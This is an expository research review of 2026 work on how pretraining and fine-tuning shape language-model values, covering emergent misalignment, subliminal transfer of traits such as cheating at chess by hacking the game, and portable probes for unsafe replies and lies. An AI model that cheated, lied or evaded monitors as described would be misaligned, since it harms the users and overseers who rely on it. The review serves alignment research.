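Many developers train a reward model, a network that scores replies roughly as human raters would, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant's replies score higher. The reward model usually starts out as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the reward model keeps some of that language model's values.

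In one study, reward models scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". One developer had used the same human preference data to train a reward model on Google's Gemma and another on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. But even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words among their top ten answers.

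The pretrained base models already differed in the same way. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to it. The score is large when the models disagree about a token that at least one of them is likely to produce. They applied it to 21 pairs of post-trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 70 billion weights. In every pair, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was, and the gap generally widened as either model grew. On this question, larger models from the two families were less alike, contrary to what utility convergence would suggest.

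Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With 100,000, a gap still remained between each of these reward models and one built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

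The choice of base model can therefore affect an assistant's values in two ways, through the assistant's own pretraining and through the scores it learns to maximise. But Llama and Gemma differ in architecture as well as corpus, so the experiment does not show which aspect of pretraining is responsible. It also relies on one-word answers, which are a narrow test of values.

### Differences that tests after fine-tuning miss

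Two models that behave alike may still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with about a billion weights. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text or safety text, which described harmful requests and criticised unsafe replies to them. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

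After that, the copies scored within about one point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of replies that raters preferred relative to ones they rejected. Training on preference data about general helpfulness made all the copies less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. These are averages over three seeds, and the difference of 8.2 points is about nine times its standard deviation across seeds.

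The safety text had to be specific, since general writing about norms and AI conduct gave little or no protection. It also had to come last. When Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, only the copy trained on the safety text last kept the advantage. The result resembles Lenski's bacteria, in which an earlier change made citrate use more likely long before any cell could use citrate. In both cases, a test of current behaviour alone would miss such a difference.

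The effect nearly disappeared when the 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the earlier training data. Commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens, so 500 million at the end would probably have little effect. But developers often end pretraining with a much larger share of selected data, which could have a stronger effect.

### Five ways to train in an opinion

The fine-tuning experiment in which Liu and colleagues varied the share of Democratic answers shows how much the training method matters. They compared five post-training paths, all of which began with supervised fine-tuning. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, the model produces several answers to the same question and learns to favour those with above-average rewards.

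Most training paths exaggerated the majority opinion in the data. When 60 per cent of the answers in the final stage were Democratic, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with Democrats was between 0.70 and 0.77 on four of the paths. On the path that used DPO and then GRPO, agreement reached 0.74 only when 80 per cent of the answers were Democratic. The degree of exaggeration depended more on the path than on which of three base models was used.

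To see how much their results depended on chance, Liu and colleagues repeated the political experiments with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the starting values of the added weights and the random sampling in GRPO. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the path and the base model. This variation is small compared with the effect of the data, which can move the score from almost 0 to almost 1. But it is about as large as the differences among the four similar paths, so those differences may be due to chance. The seeds affected only post-training, so the experiments do not measure how much political leaning would vary if pretraining were repeated.

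Seeds may matter more for other traits. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with different seeds, some cognitive biases were near zero in one run and much stronger in another. The general pattern became clear only after they averaged over seeds.

The paths also differ in how easily later training can undo an opinion. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every model back to agreeing equally with both parties, however partisan it had been. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they started. On some paths that included GRPO, no mixture made the most partisan models neutral.

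An opinion that later training has removed can still affect how a model responds to pressure. Liu and colleagues compared models that all ended training close to neutral. They told each one to ignore its earlier instructions and give the answer of the party it agreed with less. Models that had been neutral from the first stage switched 58 per cent of the relevant answers, while those that had started out Republican switched 7 per cent and those that had started out Democratic switched 5 per cent. In the experiment with safety text, too, models with similar scores differed because of their history.

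### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's general behavior. Betley and colleagues discovered one such change, emergent misalignment, in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports producing the same effect in other ways, including by reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

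Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice can make it misaligned on other subjects, as fine-tuning on bad code can. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On questions about other subjects, 27 to 35 per cent of the models' answers were coherent but clearly misaligned.

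The damage is uneven and partly predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was to that data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. How the original model represents a question therefore affects whether the misbehaviour spreads to it.

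Li and colleagues take this trend with distance as evidence against the idea that the model adopts an evil persona, because models that were only instructed to act evil didn't show it. The trend does count against a complete change of character, but it is weaker evidence against Marks and colleagues' view that fine-tuning makes some characters more likely than others. On that view, a question that resembles the training data could make the malicious characters even more likely.

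Seemingly minor features of the data can also have a large effect. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code to complete instead of as advice, it produced about half as much misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that further harmless training could hide the misalignment in general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resembled the original data.

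### One direction or several

If different narrow datasets all cause broad misbehaviour, they may do so through the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 by looking for a direction in each fine-tuned model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Haseeb and Tahir calculate such a direction as

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{mis}}-\bar h_i^{\text{al}}\right),$$

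where $\bar h_i^{\text{mis}}$ and $\bar h_i^{\text{al}}$ are the average activations over a misaligned and an aligned answer to question $i$. As Li and colleagues describe the result, Soligo and colleagues found that directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Adding such a direction to a model's activations could cause misalignment, and removing it could reduce misalignment, even in a model fine-tuned on different data.

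Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of datasets. They fine-tuned copies of two models, Olmo and Qwen, and averaged the similarities over layers.

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
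| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets were ordinary conversation, and much less similar when one was code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. So no single direction works for every dataset. But the average difference between two sets of answers reflects style and content as well as alignment. Shared style could make the directions from two advice datasets more similar, and a difference in style could hide a component that advice and code have in common.

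Other evidence suggests that the advice datasets do have similar effects inside the model. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their three models by how far each head moved the activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the top five with the original model's heads reduced misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent in the finance model, from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports model and from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical model. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine questions, and none of the models had been fine-tuned on code. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changes the weights in similar directions, and that averaging the weights of two such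 models produces a model that is still harmful.

The reason may be that the optimiser reaches broad misbehaviour more easily than narrow misbehaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* attributes this explanation to a 2026 paper by Soligo's group. Consistent with it, Zhang and colleagues tried to find a different solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better in general.

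These comparisons of directions, heads and weights all involve copies of one trained model, so the similarities may be inherited from that model. Before fine-tuning, the copies had the same concepts of harm and bad advice and the same layout of neurons. A direction they share after fine-tuning shows that the original model could easily be changed in that direction to misbehave broadly, but it doesn't show that a separately pretrained model would have the same direction.

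Emergent misalignment occurs in many separately pretrained models, though not always in the same form. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed greatly in which kinds they showed.

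## Traits passed between models of common origin

Copies of one base model can pass traits to each other through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model (the student) on the rest. Afterwards the student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

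The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat in 3.1 per cent of its answers before training and in 91.1 per cent after training on the teacher's numbers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, named the cat in 2.9 per cent. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears if a Qwen student's system prompt differs between fine-tuning and testing.

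Behaviour can pass in the same way as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess environment in which a model can win only by hacking the game. They steered a teacher to cheat, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent before training. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

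Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models built on the same base model but mostly not between models built on different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a skill. They fine-tuned a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A student built on another developer's model, Nemotron, reached 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the task, as it reached 80.9 per cent when trained on letter counting directly.

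### Why a shared starting point helps

A short calculation derived from Li and colleagues' equations explains much of this. Suppose both models start from the weights $\theta$, and acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $D$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, evaluated at $\theta$ on the inputs the student will train on. To first order, the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed by $JD$.

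The student learns to match the teacher's outputs. If its loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta=\eta\,J^\top JD.$$

The inner product of this step with $D$ is

$$D^\top\Delta=\eta\,D^\top J^\top JD=\eta\,\lVert JD\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. The product is zero only if the teacher's change had no first-order effect on its outputs for those inputs. Suppose $D$ was a small gradient step that made the teacher more likely to answer "owl", so that it points in the direction in which that likelihood rises fastest. To first order, the student's step cannot make the student less likely to answer "owl", and will usually make it more likely, even if the training data contain only numbers.

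The guarantee disappears when the student starts from other weights. Write $J_T$ for the teacher's matrix and $J_S$ for the student's. The two models' outputs already differed by some amount $r$ before the teacher acquired the trait, so the student's step is $\eta J_S^\top(r+J_TD)$. Subtracting the step of a control student, which learns from the teacher's original outputs, removes $r$. The inner product with $D$ is then

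$$\eta\,(J_SD)\cdot(J_TD),$$

which is no longer a square and can be negative. Take a network with one output and two weights, and let $D=(1,-1)$ and $J_T=(3,1)$, so that $J_TD=2$. A student with the same matrix gets an inner product of $4\eta$. A student with $J_S=(1,3)$ has $J_SD=-2$ and gets $-4\eta$, so it moves away from the teacher. Even a positive product would mean little in this case, because $D$ need not be the direction that makes the second network prefer owls. If the networks differ in size, $D$ is not even a possible change to the student's weights.

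The calculation covers one small training step, but real students take many. Li and colleagues argue that part of each later step keeps the same helpful form, while most of the rest behaves like noise and averages out. They tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, without digits or their labels, and learned to match some extra outputs of the teacher that had no role in the teacher's own training. It then classified 75 per cent of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only 9.5 per cent, about as good as guessing, when it had different ones.

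### What two models have to share

The guarantee applies only to models that start fine-tuning from the same weights, which for language models means the same trained base model. It does not cover two base models that started pretraining from the same random weights but were trained on the text in a different order. Tang and colleagues therefore used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families to test which parts of a common origin matter.

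They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then had it write number sequences. After filtering the sequences, they trained students on 10,000 of them. Each student had a matched control trained on numbers from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning. They repeated this with many training settings and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of base models. For those students, they measured how much the probability exceeded the matched control's.

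| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
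| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a share above 6 per cent in any of these rows, so some transfer occurs even between models with different starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. In Pythia, this transfer is much weaker than transfer within one model, and sharing the starting weights preserves part of the effect.

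The Pythia medians combine four animals with very different gains, so they need some care. For dogs alone, the four medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6 points, and sharing only the data order gave no significant advantage over sharing neither the data order nor the starting weights.

Even the same recipe does not reproduce the same model closely enough for full transfer. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights and data order, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the machines add up numbers, so tiny rounding differences can accumulate during training. Transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models that had read the data in different orders. (They also discovered that the published PolyPythia models meant to differ only in starting weights actually shared them, and had to train new ones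 for the comparison.)

In OLMo, transfer was again strongest within one trained model, but shared starting weights gave no detectable advantage between different models. The OLMo models with shared starting weights learned from different corpora, whereas the corresponding Pythia models learned from one corpus in different orders. The OLMo models may therefore have moved further apart during pretraining, which could explain the lack of a detectable advantage. The OLMo comparison also used only one animal, the elephant, and three corpora, so it is weak evidence that starting weights matter less in OLMo than in Pythia.

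### Whether shared weights are required

Several accounts treat shared starting weights as a requirement. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe two ways a preference could affect the numbers a teacher model writes. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or accidental connections in its weights might link cats to unrelated numbers. Only a student with the same accidental connections could learn the preference from the second kind of link.

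One experiment added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken meaningful links and add accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, which is good evidence that accidental links can carry a preference. But the teacher and student always had the same noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether separately trained models share any useful links.

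Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reach a similar conclusion from activations. They found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. Adding such a vector changes what a model writes about cats and also has model-specific side effects on unrelated text. Filtering removes the writing about cats but leaves the side effects. When they compared Qwen and OLMo, adding a trait's vector to the model that wrote the numbers made those numbers easier for it to predict, but adding OLMo's own vector for the same trait to OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder for it to predict.

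Tang and colleagues' results rule out a strict requirement for shared weights. This is compatible with the derivation, which shows only that shared weights are sufficient to push the student in the right direction, not that they are necessary. The results may also explain why others found no effect, since a gain of a point or two that appears only with some training settings is easy to miss in an experiment with a few students.

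Transfer can also fail for reasons other than different origins. Tang and colleagues paired snapshots from a single Pythia training run and found that some were good teachers but poor students. The snapshot at 85,000 steps, for instance, passed a preference to later snapshots more strongly than to itself. The abilities to convey a preference through numbers and to pick one up developed separately during pretraining, so one failed pair is weak evidence about what two model families share.

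The evidence for transfer between unrelated models comes mostly from small models. In Pythia, the strongest cases often followed long training on numbers, which also made the student worse at modelling ordinary text. The Pythia and OLMo models also divide text into similar tokens. Large commercial models would therefore probably pass little to each other through numbers alone, though the amount is uncertain.

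### Private links and public ones

Ordinary text carries preferences between model families more easily than numbers do. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) passed on a favourable view of subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin by training student models on another family's normal-looking answers to open-ended questions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between models is possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. Answers to such questions can express an attitude in ways that any model of human language would pick up, even if a human reader misses them.

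Tang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replaced numbers with probabilities. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between models in most pairings, and teachers built on the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. The training text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison sharply reduced transfer when teacher and student came from the same model, and left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

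Any model of English links a preference for bears to the word "bear". The links between a preference and particular numbers are mostly model-specific. They work best within one trained model and partly survive between Pythia models with the same starting weights, which fits the finding that few individual neurons match across random seeds. A preference acquired through such links is therefore a homology, meaning a trait shared through common origin, and isn't evidence of convergence.

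The weak transfer between unrelated models may have two explanations. The models may have learned some of the same associations from human text, such as between cats and nine, or similar training methods may produce similar accidental links. Testing a trait that no corpus could contain would help to separate these possibilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on such a trait, predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights. A student built from the same base model then learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, with digits and task-related words filtered out. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variance in the small network's outputs, compared with 27 per cent for the best linear formula. If this skill also passed between separately trained models, shared associations in human text could not be the reason.

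Different models seem to share a coarse arrangement of traits, even if the numbers that convey a trait in one model would convey little to another. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities, and measured how each student's preferences changed across the whole set. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's probability of "green" more than "emerald". They repeated this within each of five models, then compared the models' patterns of transfer between broad groups, such as hues or regions. The typical correlation between two models was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals.

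The trait that passes between models may not always be a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and others on numbers from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42 per cent of answers and the second in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. These students had apparently acquired the topic without the teacher's attitude to it. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers when their teachers loved it, but in only 3 per cent when their teachers hated it.

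## Whether probes, steering vectors and feature labels carry over to other models

A preference hidden in number sequences transfers well only between copies of the same trained model. Safety researchers need their results to carry over to different models, because developers keep replacing their models and each replacement could otherwise require new labelled data, new probes and new tests.

### Method, finding, tool and guarantee

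Results about one model come in several kinds, which need different amounts of shared structure:

- A method, such as a recipe for training a probe on labelled examples, needs only that the second model encodes the concept in some form the recipe can find.
- A finding, such as "the middle layers contain a direction for harm", needs the second model to have the same structure at the level of detail that the finding describes.
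- A tool, such as one particular probe, steering vector or labelled feature, also needs a usable translation between the two models' activations.
- A safety guarantee, such as "this monitor will catch every attempt to deceive", needs the translated tool to work on all inputs within its scope, including rare ones and ones that someone has designed to defeat it.

Methods of analysis carry over to other models most easily, but the findings they produce may not. The same analysis found circles in some networks trained on modular addition and nothing as regular in others. Most recent experiments test whether tools, such as probes and steering vectors, carry over.

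### How a linear map carries a direction

Suppose a researcher has a probe and a steering vector for model $A$ and wants to use them in model $B$. The two models' activations are not directly comparable and may differ in length, so she runs both models on the same neutral text, such as encyclopedia sentences, and fits a linear map from one set of activations to the other:

$$h_B\approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A+b_{A\to B}.$$

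She fits a second map, $M_{B\to A}$ with offset $b_{B\to A}$, in the opposite direction. Neither fit uses labels for the concept she cares about.

A steering vector $\delta$ is a change in the activations. If $h_A$ becomes $h_A+\delta$, the predicted activation in $B$ changes by

$$\big(M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta)+b_{A\to B}\big)-\big(M_{A\to B}h_A+b_{A\to B}\big)=M_{A\to B}\,\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector goes through the forward map.

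A probe with weights $w$ gives the score $w^\top h_A$. In model $B$ only $h_B$ is available, so the researcher replaces $h_A$ with its estimate from the reverse map:

$$w^\top h_A\approx w^\top\big(M_{B\to A}h_B+b_{B\to A}\big)=\big(M_{B\to A}^\top w\big)^\top h_B+\text{constant}.$$

The probe for $B$ is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to $w$. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change their order.

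For example, suppose each model has two activations and $M_{A\to B}=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$. Model $B$ stores the first quantity at twice the size and the second at half the size. The reverse map is $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,2)$, which is its own transpose. The steering vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,\,0.5)$, while the probe $(1,1)$ becomes $(0.5,\,2)$. Changing units has a similar effect. A distance is a larger number in centimetres than in metres, so the price per centimetre is a smaller number than the price per metre.

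If she confuses the rules, the translated probe can give different scores to inputs that the original probe scored equally. For example, the activations $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ both score 4 on the original probe. In model $B$ they become $(6,\,0.5)$ and $(2,\,1.5)$, and the correctly translated probe again gives 4 for each. If she had applied the forward map to the probe instead, the scores would be 12.25 and 4.75. Both rules give the same vector when the map is a pure rotation, so the distinction matters only where one model stretches the other's space.

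### Reading and steering in three model families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors carry over between models. They fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with between 8 and 12 billion weights, using 12,800 neutral texts.

Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept is not the best one for changing it. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and let $\Sigma$ describe how much activations vary among answers of the same kind. Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions

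$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ helps a probe by giving little weight to directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches $\Delta\mu$. In all three models, probing worked best at a fairly small $\lambda$, and steering worked best with a direction closer to $\Delta\mu$. In Gemma, the extreme case, the mean difference for truthfulness hardly distinguished true answers from false ones, but adding it still made the model favour true answers.

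For each ordered pair of models, they compared the transferred tool with the target model's own. They scored probes by how far their AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, exceeded the 0.5 expected from guessing. They scored steering vectors by their effect on the model's answers, after scaling each vector to disturb predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

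| Concept | Probe performance kept | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Whether the model can answer a question | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment together, steering kept less than probing in 11 of 12 cases. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to count 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and under 50 per cent as weak. By those criteria, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds.

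The gap between probing and steering may also be smaller than it looks. AUC cannot exceed 1, so a probe that starts near 1 can lose much of its ability to separate the classes while its AUC falls only slightly. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of that ability, and steering did worse in only nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment worse than neutral text, explaining 13 to 47 per cent of the variance compared with 48 to 70 per cent, so poor mapping may account for some of the lost steering effect. The 12 cases come from three models, so one unusual model can affect many of them.

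The control experiments confirm that the choice of rule matters. When Sadeghi and Becker sent probes into Gemma through the forward map, the probes kept −10 to 17 per cent of their above-chance performance, compared with 86 to 91 per cent under the correct rule. A transferred tool can also work without matching the version derived from the target model itself. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own mean difference or pointed slightly away from it, yet they had about 70 per cent of its effect. So a successful transfer shows that the direction works in the second model, but not that both models encode the concept in the same way.

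### Rotating a word from one model to another

Steering seems to transfer better between models when the concepts are single words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word at that point in the text or later. For each of 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, they fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's on 6,000 words, then used it to carry over the vectors for 300 other words.

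Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely and "carburettor" less likely. Murphy and Brostow therefore compared how the transferred vector and the receiving model's own vector affected about 2,500 other words. With a rotation, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92 per cent of the correlation possible with any linear map. This percentage describes how well the pattern of side effects matches, not how strong the transferred vector is compared with the model's own.

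Transferred vectors had much weaker effects between modalities than within them. Murphy and Brostow exchanged vectors between 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. The vectors had some effect in both directions in all 437 pairs, but only 20 to 23 per cent as much as the receiving model's own vector. About two-thirds of the effect on the classifiers was shared by closely related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog would mostly promote dogs in general. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which text and image models agreed better on broad categories than on details.

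Image networks trained without labels did not align with language models on this measure, although their activations did align. The language models and the classifiers both have outputs that stand for human words or class names. The ability to steer one model with another's vector may therefore depend on the two models sharing human categories at the output. That would make this ability contingent on human data, which similar activations need not be.

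Transfer within a model family is an easier test, because the models differ in size but usually learn from the same corpus. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained forward and reverse maps between two models together, so that each map nearly undid the other. A probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million weights and transferred to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that switch a model's replies from English to another language transferred less evenly. Between two Gemma models, they worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and very few languages had a success rate near the average.

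Some tests can hardly detect whether a transfer has worked. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal on 20 ordered pairs of models, in which translated steering directions had a win rate of 71.0 per cent and the target model's own directions 68.0 per cent. The paper notes that this difference is not statistically significant. The baseline win rate was already 65.7 per cent, which left little room for any kind of steering to show an improvement.

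### Monitors that compare inputs with shared examples

A fitted map is not the only way to move a probe. One can instead describe each input by how similar it is to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the anchors, the new description of input $x$ is

$$r(x)=\big(\angle(h(x),h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \angle(h(x),h(a_k))\big),$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two activation vectors. Rotating a model's activations leaves all these angles unchanged. A probe trained on the angles in one model can therefore read another, provided that both models place inputs at similar angles to the anchors.

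In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether a probe from one model could predict another model's behaviour without any labels from the second. They used 300 to 600 anchors and combined the activations of all layers to avoid having to match layers between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so an ordinary probe from one can be applied directly to the other, but it does no better than chance. The anchored probes transferred well between these two models.

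Averaged over six models, the transferred probes kept 99 per cent of above-chance performance at predicting which answer a model would choose in a quiz, 91 per cent at predicting the correct answer, and 85 per cent at detecting unsafe replies. In a separate set of four models, they kept 88 per cent at predicting whether a half-written solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. Their AUC on this task was 0.780, almost the same as the 0.779 for ordinary probes trained on each target model.

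Some probes transferred poorly. Probes for mathematical correctness trained on other models performed near chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the model encoded the information, but differently from the other models. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, every probe transferred to a small Llama model also performed near chance, while the model's own probe worked well. Monitors for unsafe replies had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73 on two newer model families, lower than on the original six. The lowest of these figures are very uncertain because the newer models gave so few unsafe replies.

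Probes transferred better from a small model to a large one than the reverse. A quiz probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion weights had an AUC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes from the large model were almost useless on the small one, but the small model's own probe was also weak, so the small model may contain little of the signal that the probes detect.

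### A probe for lies

Lie detection is the most important application for alignment and the hardest to test properly. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used anchors to transfer deception probes between three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under instructions to give a false answer as part of a fictional game. Probes trained on one model distinguished lies from honest answers in another with an average AUC of 0.933.

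The instructions to lie all used similar wording, so the probes might have been responding to the wording instead of the lie. Nyoma therefore trained probes on the fictional game and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. When both the game and the model family changed, the average AUC was 0.821. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the wording of one prompt template.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with meaningless filler to control for length. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. From Qwen to Phi-3, however, the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning that the probe scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 responded unusually strongly to the filler, so it remains unclear whether the original probe had partly measured length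 or whether the padding itself made the test invalid.

The direction for deception could also detect lies but not steer the model. Nyoma added it to Qwen's activations on eight facts the model knew, hoping to produce a plausible lie, and subtracted it while the model was lying, hoping to recover the truth. Neither ever worked, and the model became incoherent or unsure instead. A developer could not use such a direction to make a model honest, even if it detects lies well in other model families.

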